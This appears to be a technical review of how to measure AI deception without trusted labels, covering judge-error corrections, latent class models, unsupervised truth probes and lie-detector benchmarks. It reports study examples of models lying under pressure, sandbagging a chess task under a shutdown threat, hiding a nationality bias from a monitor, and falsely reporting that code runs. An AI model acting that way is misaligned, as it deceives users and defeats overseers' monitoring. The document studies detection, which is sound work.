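Sometimes a team wants to know only how often a model deceives. It could run an AI judge over every transcript and report the share flagged, but that share mixes real cases with false alarms. If the true rate is θ, a judge flags p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

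If a judge has the reference's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 and flags 12.5% of transcripts, the estimated true rate is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%. The team can't use this estimate to identify which transcripts are deceptive.

The denominator is called Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that a judge's errors multiply every real difference between models by J. If one model deceives in 10% of transcripts and another in 14%, this judge reports 12.5% and 15.5%, so a four-point difference becomes three. Dividing by J restores the difference but also magnifies the sampling noise. For a judge barely better than chance, with a J of 0.10, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

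The calculation requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. They treat the human labels as the truth, so those labels serve as the oracle. In one of their examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and passes 30% of all answers. Getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points then takes about 200 human labels, however many verdicts the judge gives.

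The correction still works when deception is more common in the calibration set than in real use. Suppose half the calibration transcripts are deceptive, against 10% in deployment, and the judge's error rates are the same in both. The corrected estimate is still 10%. A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's rate on the large deployment set and adds the average gap between trusted labels and judge verdicts on the small calibration set. In this example, the judge flags 42.5% of the calibration transcripts when 50% are deceptive, a gap of 7.5 points. Adding that to the 12.5% it flags in deployment gives 20%, twice the true rate. However, if the calibration set is a random sample of the deployment cases, prediction-powered inference is unbiased whatever kinds of error the judge makes.

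Neither method works when the calibration set is easier than deployment. Suppose engineers can label only blatant sabotage, and the judge catches 95% of it with a specificity of 0.95. In deployment the sabotage is subtler, and the judge catches 40% of it with the same specificity. If the true rate is 10%, the judge flags 8.5% of transcripts. The correction turns this into (0.085 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 3.9%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. Labelling additional blatant cases would only narrow the confidence interval around 3.9%.

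### What can be estimated with no oracle

Whether the error rates can be estimated from the detectors' verdicts alone depends partly on the number of equations and unknowns. Two detectors on one set of transcripts produce four outcomes: both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, or neither does. The four shares must add up to one, so the data provide three independent numbers. Even if errors are independent, there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of transcripts that are deceptive.

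In the running example, the reference and the detector both flag 74 transcripts, the reference alone flags 51, the detector alone flags 61 and neither flags 814. These counts came from 100 deceptive transcripts and a detector that catches 90% of them. But they fit equally well if 227 transcripts are deceptive, the reference catches 55% of them, the detector catches 59% and neither raises any false alarms. We could not tell which account is correct by collecting more data of the same kind.

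Adding a second population can make it possible to estimate the error rates of two tests without a trusted standard. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses this approach, called the Hui-Walter design. The two populations must differ in how common the condition is, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the tests' errors must be independent. The data then provide six numbers, and there are six unknowns because the second population adds only its own prevalence.

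Suppose 40% of the second set of transcripts are deceptive. The detector then flags 83% of the transcripts that the reference flags. Under the account with no false alarms, that share would be 59% in every population, so the second set rules that account out. Swapping "deceptive" and "honest" throughout still gives a mirror-image solution, which the team can discard only by assuming that the detectors beat chance. Extra populations also let the team check the model. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* applies the design to two COVID-19 tests in three groups of patients, which gives nine numbers for seven unknowns.

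The requirement that each detector perform equally well in both populations may be hard to meet with AI systems. A team could compare transcripts from two models, one of which deceives more often, but that model may well also deceive in different ways, which a detector might catch more or less easily.

The Dawid-Skene model uses more detectors instead of more populations, and gives each judge its own table of error rates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of AI judges. The usual fitting procedure starts by guessing each item's label, for instance by majority vote. It estimates every judge's error rates as if those guesses were right, then uses them to recalculate each label's probability, giving more weight to judges that seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

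With three detectors and yes-or-no verdicts, there are eight possible patterns, hence seven independent numbers, and seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows why this is enough. If errors are independent, the covariance between the verdicts of detectors 1 and 2 is:

C₁₂ = π(1 − π) J₁J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the detectors' values of Youden's J. Two detectors agree more than chance only because both respond to the truth. Multiplying C₁₂ by C₁₃ and dividing by C₂₃ leaves π(1 − π)J₁², which isolates the first detector. A similar product over all three verdicts, T, then separates π from the J values, since T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = 1/[π(1 − π)] − 4. The method needs three detectors that each carry some information about the truth.

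Both designs fail when detectors share errors, because the calculation doesn't use the meaning of "deceptive". It finds whatever hidden division of the transcripts would make the detectors' errors independent. Suppose 60% of deceptive transcripts are blatant and 40% are subtle. Every detector flags all the blatant ones. Each treats the subtle ones exactly like honest transcripts, flagging 5% of both independently of the other detectors. The division that fits this data perfectly is between the blatant transcripts and all the others. Hui-Walter and Dawid-Skene would both estimate sensitivity at 100% when it is actually 62%, and if 10% of the transcripts were deceptive, they would estimate 6%. No test of the model's fit could catch the error, and adding more detectors of this kind would make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

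Allowing for shared errors adds more unknowns to the equations than the data can determine. In the two-detector case, it adds one covariance for deceptive transcripts and one for honest ones, making eight unknowns for six numbers. Three populations give nine of each, but the equations partly repeat one another, so they still can't determine all the unknowns. Every population is a blend of two fixed patterns of verdicts, one for deceptive transcripts and one for honest ones. Data from any number of populations show the line along which the blends lie, but not where the two pure patterns are on that line, which the independence assumption had determined.

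Less extreme cases can leave traces in the data, but the standard checks are poor at identifying their source. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four tests, two of which shared errors on sick patients, under 504 combinations of settings. A model that assumed independence typically overstated the sensitivity of the linked tests, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum near 40. A common diagnostic plot showed a poor fit in 74.3% of cases. However, it identified the linked pair only 12.1% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unlinked tests 64.9% of the time, so an analyst who relied on it would usually have changed the wrong part of the model.

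In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that AI judges share errors even when they come from different companies. In Kohli's test of nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a related model to repeated verdicts from AI judges. In the 35 settings where the judge beat chance, the version without human labels missed the true rate by 12.2 points on average, compared with 2.7 points when it had some human labels. In seven other settings, the judge did no better than chance, and the version without human labels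 tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

These models still have some use. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes from simulations that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. A team with no oracle could reasonably fit a latent class model to see how its conclusions change, but the result depends on assuming independence, which the verdicts alone cannot establish. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes about rankings that, without trusted labels or assumptions about the judges, even unlimited verdicts generally do not determine which model is better.

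### How many trusted labels a judge can save

If some trusted labels are necessary, a cheap AI judge might still reduce the number needed. Dorner and colleagues work out the largest possible reduction. They suppose that a team has trusted labels for a random sample of cases and as many judge verdicts as it likes, and wants an unbiased estimate of how often a model succeeds. For yes-or-no verdicts, they prove that no unbiased method beats a version of prediction-powered inference that chooses the best weight for the judge's verdicts. With unlimited verdicts, n trusted labels then give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) trusted labels would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the judge in the running example, ρ² is 0.46, so 100 trusted labels give as precise an estimate as about 186 would without the judge.

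Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds at its task, then ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge can therefore reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, always by flagging a good answer. The judge then flags 20% of answers, and half of those flags are false. Its errors are as common as the failures the team wants to measure, so adding its verdicts to 100 trusted labels gives at most the precision of 180 trusted labels. The judge still agrees with the truth on 90% of answers, so its agreement rate doesn't reveal the problem.

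The limit held fairly well when Dorner and colleagues applied their formula to real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged a far weaker one. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled it. The theorem allows larger savings where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. Clever sampling might also help somewhat, but in their tests it rarely gained more than a factor of two over similar sampling without a judge.

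The corrected estimate can even have a higher variance than an estimate that uses the same human labels to measure the rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, and none of the seven judges they tried gave the corrected estimate a lower variance. GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. By their formula, the judge in the running example would produce a variance about 16% higher than human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference does better with the same judge because it also uses the labelled sample's direct information about the rate. The correction ignores that information, which is why it can tolerate a calibration set with a different rate.

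Two recent methods adapt these ideas to safety decisions. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, while controlling the chance of approving a model that exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge would flag 12.5% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judge verdicts and a 5% chance of wrongly approving such a model, a team that knew the judge's error rates exactly could approve any model flagged less than 12.0% of the time. If the team had to estimate those rates from 500 human-labelled outputs, 50 of them failures, the threshold would fall to about 10.6%, and a model would need a true failure rate of about 7.5% to have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call the disadvantage of not knowing the error rates the "Oracle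 Gap".

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges suggested by the human labels. This reduces noise when labels are scarce but introduces some bias, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which covers unbiased methods, does not strictly apply. The gains are still modest. The average squared error fell by up to about 9%, or about 30% when Shen and colleagues also fitted separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence.

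Both methods assume that the human labels are correct and that the labelled cases come from the same source as the ones the judge scores alone. A team making a substitute claim can meet the second assumption by sending a random sample of its transcripts to the engineers, but a team making an extension claim can't, because the engineers cannot label the hard transcripts. If the team drops those transcripts, the guarantee covers only the easy ones.

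## Truth probes trained without labels

A team that cannot label its hard transcripts might try a method that needs no labels. The best-known one for truth probes is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They hoped a language model represents whether a statement is true even when it writes something false. They also hoped logic could help find this representation, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

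### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts by turning each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It runs both through the model and records the activations at the end of each. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from that of every "No" text.

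The team then trains a probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ the score of the "No" text, the loss for the pair is:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training minimizes the average loss. The first term rewards consistency, meaning the two probabilities add up to one. The second rewards confidence, since a probe could otherwise be perfectly consistent by answering 0.5 every time. Scores of p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25 and two scores of 0.9 give 1.45. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for scores of 0.9 and 0.2.

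This loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that scores the two texts 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that scores them 0.1 and 0.9, so someone has to make that choice after training.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, and adjusting their answers so that each of the two options was chosen half the time, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels, which served as the ceiling, reached 83.7%. In another test, they put absurd questions and answers before the prompt. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the extra text may simply have confused the model, and the result is not clear evidence that CCS can see through a model's false output.

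### Why consistency does not pick out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach as low a CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions as by tracking truth. For example, a probe could score the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 whenever the question contains the word "cat", and do the reverse whenever it doesn't. Its loss is zero because its answers are perfectly consistent and confident, even though its scores don't depend on which answer is true.

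The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find one, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, the probes recovered her opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her answer instead of the right one, though the probes differed only in their random starting points.

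Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain part of this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. The confidence term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the most prominent difference between two texts may not be whether they are true. In a dataset about likely causes and effects, the strongest direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, while the second strongest predicted the right answer 70% of the time. On another dataset, 30 CCS probes trained from different starting points had accuracies between 49% and 90%.

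Their alternative method lists the contrasting directions in order of strength. If several are about equally strong, the team can tell without labels that the pairs differ in more than one way. It still doesn't know which direction represents truth, and Schouten and Bloem needed the correct answers to find that the second direction did better.

### Internal coherence maximisation

A newer method searches for labels that fit together instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) call it internal coherence maximisation (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It isn't a probe, but it makes the same claim to need no labels. It gives a complete set of labels the score:

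U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability a pretrained model gives to each example's label when given all the other labelled examples. Simple rules identify contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being labelled correct. Without these rules, the search can give every example the same label, which is very predictable. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and avoiding contradictions.

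The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on. The team then trains the model on the labels the search produced.

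The results were surprisingly good:

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on the comparison labels | CCS, best layer and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label each) | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (reference labels) | not reported |

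The gender task is the most interesting for validation. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, but the reference labels didn't depend on guesses because the writers had stated their own gender. It's a rare example of a label-free method doing better than people on a task where someone can still check the answers.

ICM works only if the model already has the relevant concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because that rule doesn't follow from the model's concept of a good poem. ICM could fail in the same way for a safety team whose definition of sabotage differs from the model's.

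Reference labels enter this work mostly through grading, which is legitimate. For the maths task, the grading labels came partly from an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked each solution's steps against a worked answer. Wen and colleagues set α without validation data, lowering it when the search rejected too many labels. They chose about eight starting labels because preliminary runs with none performed nearly at random, and they probably needed reference labels to measure that performance. The CCS figures are the best over all layers and both signs, which favours CCS and makes ICM's lead more convincing.

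The researchers doubted their own results, so they reran the method from a file with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. These checks are good evidence that the program didn't use the labels, but they don't show whether the labels influenced earlier choices.

Simpler methods may work about as well. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. In one, the model labels the examples repeatedly, each time guided by its previous answers. According to Canavan and colleagues, this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, calls the search for coherence unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised.

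### Choosing the layer and the sign

CCS's training loss uses no labels, so an audit should focus on the choices around it. Research teams have made these choices quite differently.

Burns and colleagues normally read the last layer, and for some models they chose between two parts by taking the one with the lower training loss. These choices need no labels. To decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true", they scored both options against the test set's labels and kept the more accurate one. They also balanced the true and false answers in each dataset, which requires an answer key.

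Canavan and colleagues used answer keys to choose the layer and the sign, and to filter their maths data. They chose the layer on which CCS did best on the unmodified GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the sign that gave the highest AUROC.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, uses the highest-numbered layer available by default. It chooses the sign of the score using training-set labels, and discloses this. This is better than using test labels, but the finished detector has still used an oracle.

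*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a version of CCS that chooses both its layer and its sign without trusted labels. It keeps the layer with the lowest loss and picks the sign that agrees with a weak supervisor on most examples.

| Work | Layer | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Last layer by default | Higher test accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues, for the CCS comparison | Highest accuracy | Higher accuracy |
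| Canavan and colleagues | Best CCS result on unmodified GSM8K | Higher AUROC |
| *OpenHalDet* | Highest-numbered by default | Agreement with training labels |
| *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* | Lowest CCS loss | Agreement with a weak supervisor |

Using labels to choose each probe's sign raises the average reported AUROC even when the probes are uninformative. Suppose a set of uninformative probes has AUROCs distributed normally around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Reversing a probe that scores 0.42 gives a score of 0.58, so someone who always keeps the better sign reports 0.50 plus the probe's distance from 0.50. That distance averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations, which is 0.08 here. The reported AUROC therefore averages 0.58, but it would average 0.50 if a coin toss decided each sign.

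Choosing among layers adds more, because the experimenter keeps the largest of several distances. With four independent layers, the best layer and sign would average about 0.65, and with 32, about 0.73. Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the real increase is probably well below the one calculated for 32 independent layers.

A new test set doesn't necessarily remove this gain. If the AUROCs vary only because the test set is small, new examples will bring the average back to 0.50. But a random direction may line up with truth throughout a particular dataset. New examples from that dataset would then give 0.58 again, even though choosing the right sign requires labels.

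Choosing the better sign matters much less for a good probe. If the AUROCs average 0.70 with the same spread, it adds only about 0.002. Nor can the choice of sign explain much of the 71.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues report. On a test set of 400 questions, keeping the better sign would raise the average accuracy of random guessing from 50% to only about 52%. A probe that picked up an accidental pattern could gain more, so a CCS result just above chance is hard to interpret.

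### Can a team choose without labels?

Burns and colleagues propose using logic to find the sign. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should make a false statement. The side where the probe puts the combined statement is then the "false" side. This works only if the probe has found truth and the model can judge combined statements. They describe the method as possible in principle but didn't use it for their main results.

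Choosing the probe's sign by its agreement with a weak supervisor is more practical. Suppose the probe is right 70% of the time with the correct sign, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of examples. This majority is small, but with 1,000 examples, choosing the sign that agrees more often would give the wrong sign less than 1% of the time.

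This rule can fail when the probe and the supervisor share errors. If the probe has found Alice's opinion and the supervisor defers to Alice, they will agree on most examples, and the team will be confident about the sign of a probe that detects the wrong thing. Choosing the layer with the lowest loss can fail in a similar way. Many properties fit the loss equally well, so that layer may be the one where a property other than truth is most prominent.

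AI agents developed the April 2026 procedure in an environment without reference labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Although the rules for choosing the layer and sign use no labels, trusted labels may have influenced the decision to adopt those rules through the scores.

It might be simpler to choose the sign using a few trusted labels and say so. There are only two options, so a few labels are enough. For a probe that is right 70% of the time, a majority among 25 labelled examples would pick the correct sign about 98% of the time. If those examples are easier than the target cases, the team is making an extension claim, which assumes that the sign stays the same on the harder cases.

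### Stress tests with known answers

Canavan and colleagues asked how label-free methods, and methods trained on easy labelled examples, would cope with three problems that real data may have.

The first problem is that another feature can stand out more than truth. For each maths question, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution, and the experimenters chose one at random and either changed it or added support for it. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense, probably because a professor's opinion stands out more to the model than grammar does.

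The same pattern appeared in unmodified data. The methods that sorted political statements by leaning instead of accuracy did well when the prompt asked about leaning. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except the repeated-labelling one gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

The second problem is an imbalance between true and false claims in the training set. If every claim is false, every text that calls its claim true is wrong and every text that calls it false is right. The normalisation step in CCS subtracts each group's average, which should then remove the information about truth along with the difference in wording. Yet CCS worked well when trained only on incorrect maths solutions, and the paper doesn't fully explain why.

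Imbalance lowered performance more on computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten commands, and the malicious ones downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When nearly all the training sequences were safe, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of about 0.75, which CCS on the smaller model had reached with balanced data. Even these scores may be too high, because a probe could have gained from recognising the style of a weaker AI model. Canavan and colleagues disclose that this model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

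The third problem is questions with no correct answer. The experiment mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle and spread the maths scores widely. The measure was half the variance of the maths scores divided by the variance of an equal mixture of maths and political scores. It is 100% if every opinion gets the same middling score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have identical distributions. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on this measure. The mixture is artificial, and some methods just learned to tell maths from politics, but the result should still worry a team that trusts a detector's most confident scores.

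Combining many probes helped in some cases, as did adding labelled easy examples to CCS training. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) conclude in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that no technique was reliable across all three problems.

A team without labels can use one part of this design. It can add a professor's opinion to a transcript, first on one side and then on the other, and see whether the probe's verdict changes. The opinion doesn't alter the facts, so if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The test covers only distractions the team has thought of, and a probe can pass it and still be useless.

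### When using the answers is legitimate

Researchers can reasonably reply that science needs ground truth. Without known answers, nobody could have discovered that a probe had learned to detect the word "Banana" instead of truth. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) trains its probes without labels but openly uses labels to measure their accuracy.

This defence of grading with labels also covers using them to choose a probe's sign when the question is whether a model represents truth at all. A direction and its reverse lie on the same line through the activations, so if true and false statements fall at opposite ends, the information is there whichever end a researcher calls "true". Choosing the layer needs more care, and a researcher who searches all the layers should choose one using some of the labelled examples and report its score on the rest.

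The defence doesn't support the claim that a team without labels would get the same score. That team would sometimes pick a bad layer or the wrong sign, and a fair estimate of its results has to include those cases. For the same reason, a label-free probe whose sign was chosen using the answers has an unfair advantage over a method that didn't use them.

A label-free method still requires human judgement, even when it scores well. Wen and colleagues say that if developers used ICM to train an assistant to follow written principles, people would still need to check that the model interprets those principles as intended.

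## Lie and deception detectors

Researchers can check a truth probe on any question with a known answer. Lie detectors are harder to check, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. To label a reply as a lie, someone has to know what the model believes as well as what it said.

### Labelling lies by contradiction

The usual method is to ask the model a question both neutrally and in a way that gives it a reason to answer falsely, then check whether the answers contradict each other. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) applies this method to 1,500 scenarios with human-written pressure prompts. Each scenario concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

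Ren and colleagues first give the model the pressure prompt, then ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two questions about related details. If the answers to the neutral questions are consistent, they count as the model's belief. An AI judge reads every reply and records which version of the proposition the reply asserts. A program then compares the results and counts the reply to the pressure prompt as a lie if it contradicts the belief. Evasive replies and inconsistent neutral answers are categorised separately from lies.

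This label doesn't require knowing the real poverty rate. A model that thinks the rate was 3% and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of scenarios and Grok 2 in 63.0%.

Repeating the neutral question guards against mistaking guesses for lies. Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question at random. If the neutral question is asked only once, the model's answer under pressure will contradict its neutral answer half the time, and each contradiction will look like a lie. If the question is asked five times and all five answers must agree, they will agree only one time in 16. The answer under pressure will contradict them in half of those cases, so about 3% of guesses will be labelled as lies. The protection is weaker if the model tends to repeat the same guess.

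Ren and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, they also asked it whether its last answer was true, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. Neither check tests the main assumption, that a model tells the truth when it isn't under pressure. The hand labels test only whether the AI judge read the replies correctly, and the follow-up question, like the neutral one, relies on that assumption.

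Liars' Bench, a later collection, uses a similar rule. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* (2026), a call for new test data, describes it as 72,863 labelled replies from four models in seven datasets. The lies are about the world or the model itself, and they result from the prompt or from training. A reply is a lie if the model states something it believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. The conversation can also provide evidence of what the model believes. For example, if a coding agent sees its tests fail and then reports that the code runs, the failed tests show what it had reason to believe.

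*Did you lie?* points out that all such methods are circular, because establishing a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can only contain lies that some method could already expose in at least one setting. The neutral answer serves as the oracle, but it comes from the model under suspicion, so a model that gave the same false answer under pressure and in the neutral question would pass as honest but misinformed.

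### What else a contradiction can mean

Even a real contradiction may not be deception. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They give three reasons why apparent examples of this may be something else.

Some misleading behaviour is a reflex rather than planned deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities but penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or it might just have learned to write harsher summaries for some people. Smith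 and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say it would take further experiments to tell.

Such experiments change the situation to test whether the behaviour adapts. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, apply the same reasoning to a model trained to always say that the sky is green. They don't count the model as deceptive, because it would say this whatever its listeners thought.

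Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which MASK would label as dishonest. But the reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", so Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a creative writing exercise. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. They add that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

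A prompt can also change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to make it say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and after a MASK scenario, a simple instruction to stop role-playing nearly always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what the model believed about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, though it would count as a lie under the contradiction rule. The evidence is only suggestive, since a model committed to a lie would also resist correction.

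Errors in the answer key can also make the labels wrong. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. A model counts as lying if it answers correctly when the question is harmless but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. *Did you lie?* used another AI model to check the answer key. The checker disagreed with the key for 13% of replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. Models may answer faulty questions inconsistently, and the rule then labels those answers as lies. The checker can also be wrong, but human spot checks found a similarly high error rate in the original questions.

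### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to build a detector from labels of this kind. They designed 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. In one setting, a model finds the winning queen move when its instructions describe it as a strong chess player. When the instructions say that playing too well will lead to permanent shutdown, it chooses a bishop move and stands by it when asked to reconsider. In another setting, a model copies a wrong answer marked with a star, then explains its choice without mentioning the star.

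The original labels came from simple signals, such as whether a model performed worse under pressure or agreed more often with a user who had stated an opinion. On inspection, many of these labels looked wrong. Adding the user's opinion sometimes changed the model's answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it, and the labelling rule counted every change towards it as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

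Hopkins and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 the ground truth and asked it to relabel the transcripts. About 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, which concerns whether a model judges a text differently when the text appears to be its own, 46% changed. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

They then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained each detector on half the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per group, and tested it on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and more training didn't close the gap.

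The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. Training on false claims of inability in one task helped with deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretending to lack ability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its own answer. If the process that writes the explanation never had the information that the star mattered, the model is inventing a plausible reason, not hiding the real one. The label "lie" then refers to something the detector cannot find by introspection.

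GPT-5 supplied both the training and the test labels, so shared errors may have inflated the 0.95 score. The scores of 0.70 to 0.75 may be too low if GPT-5 mislabels some of the new lie types in ways the detector did not see in training. Poor generalisation is still the most likely explanation for such a large gap, but the gap's true size is uncertain.

### Detection or agreement between models

The best result in the study came without fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, about the transcripts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. GPT-5 produced the reference labels, so this figure measures how well one language model predicts another's verdicts.

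We can estimate what a detector that only responds to real lies would score. Let *a* be the share of transcripts labelled as lies that are actually honest, and *b* the share labelled honest that are actually lies. If a detector separates real lies from honest replies perfectly, and its scores are otherwise unrelated to the labelling mistakes, then:

measured AUROC = 1 − (a + b)/2

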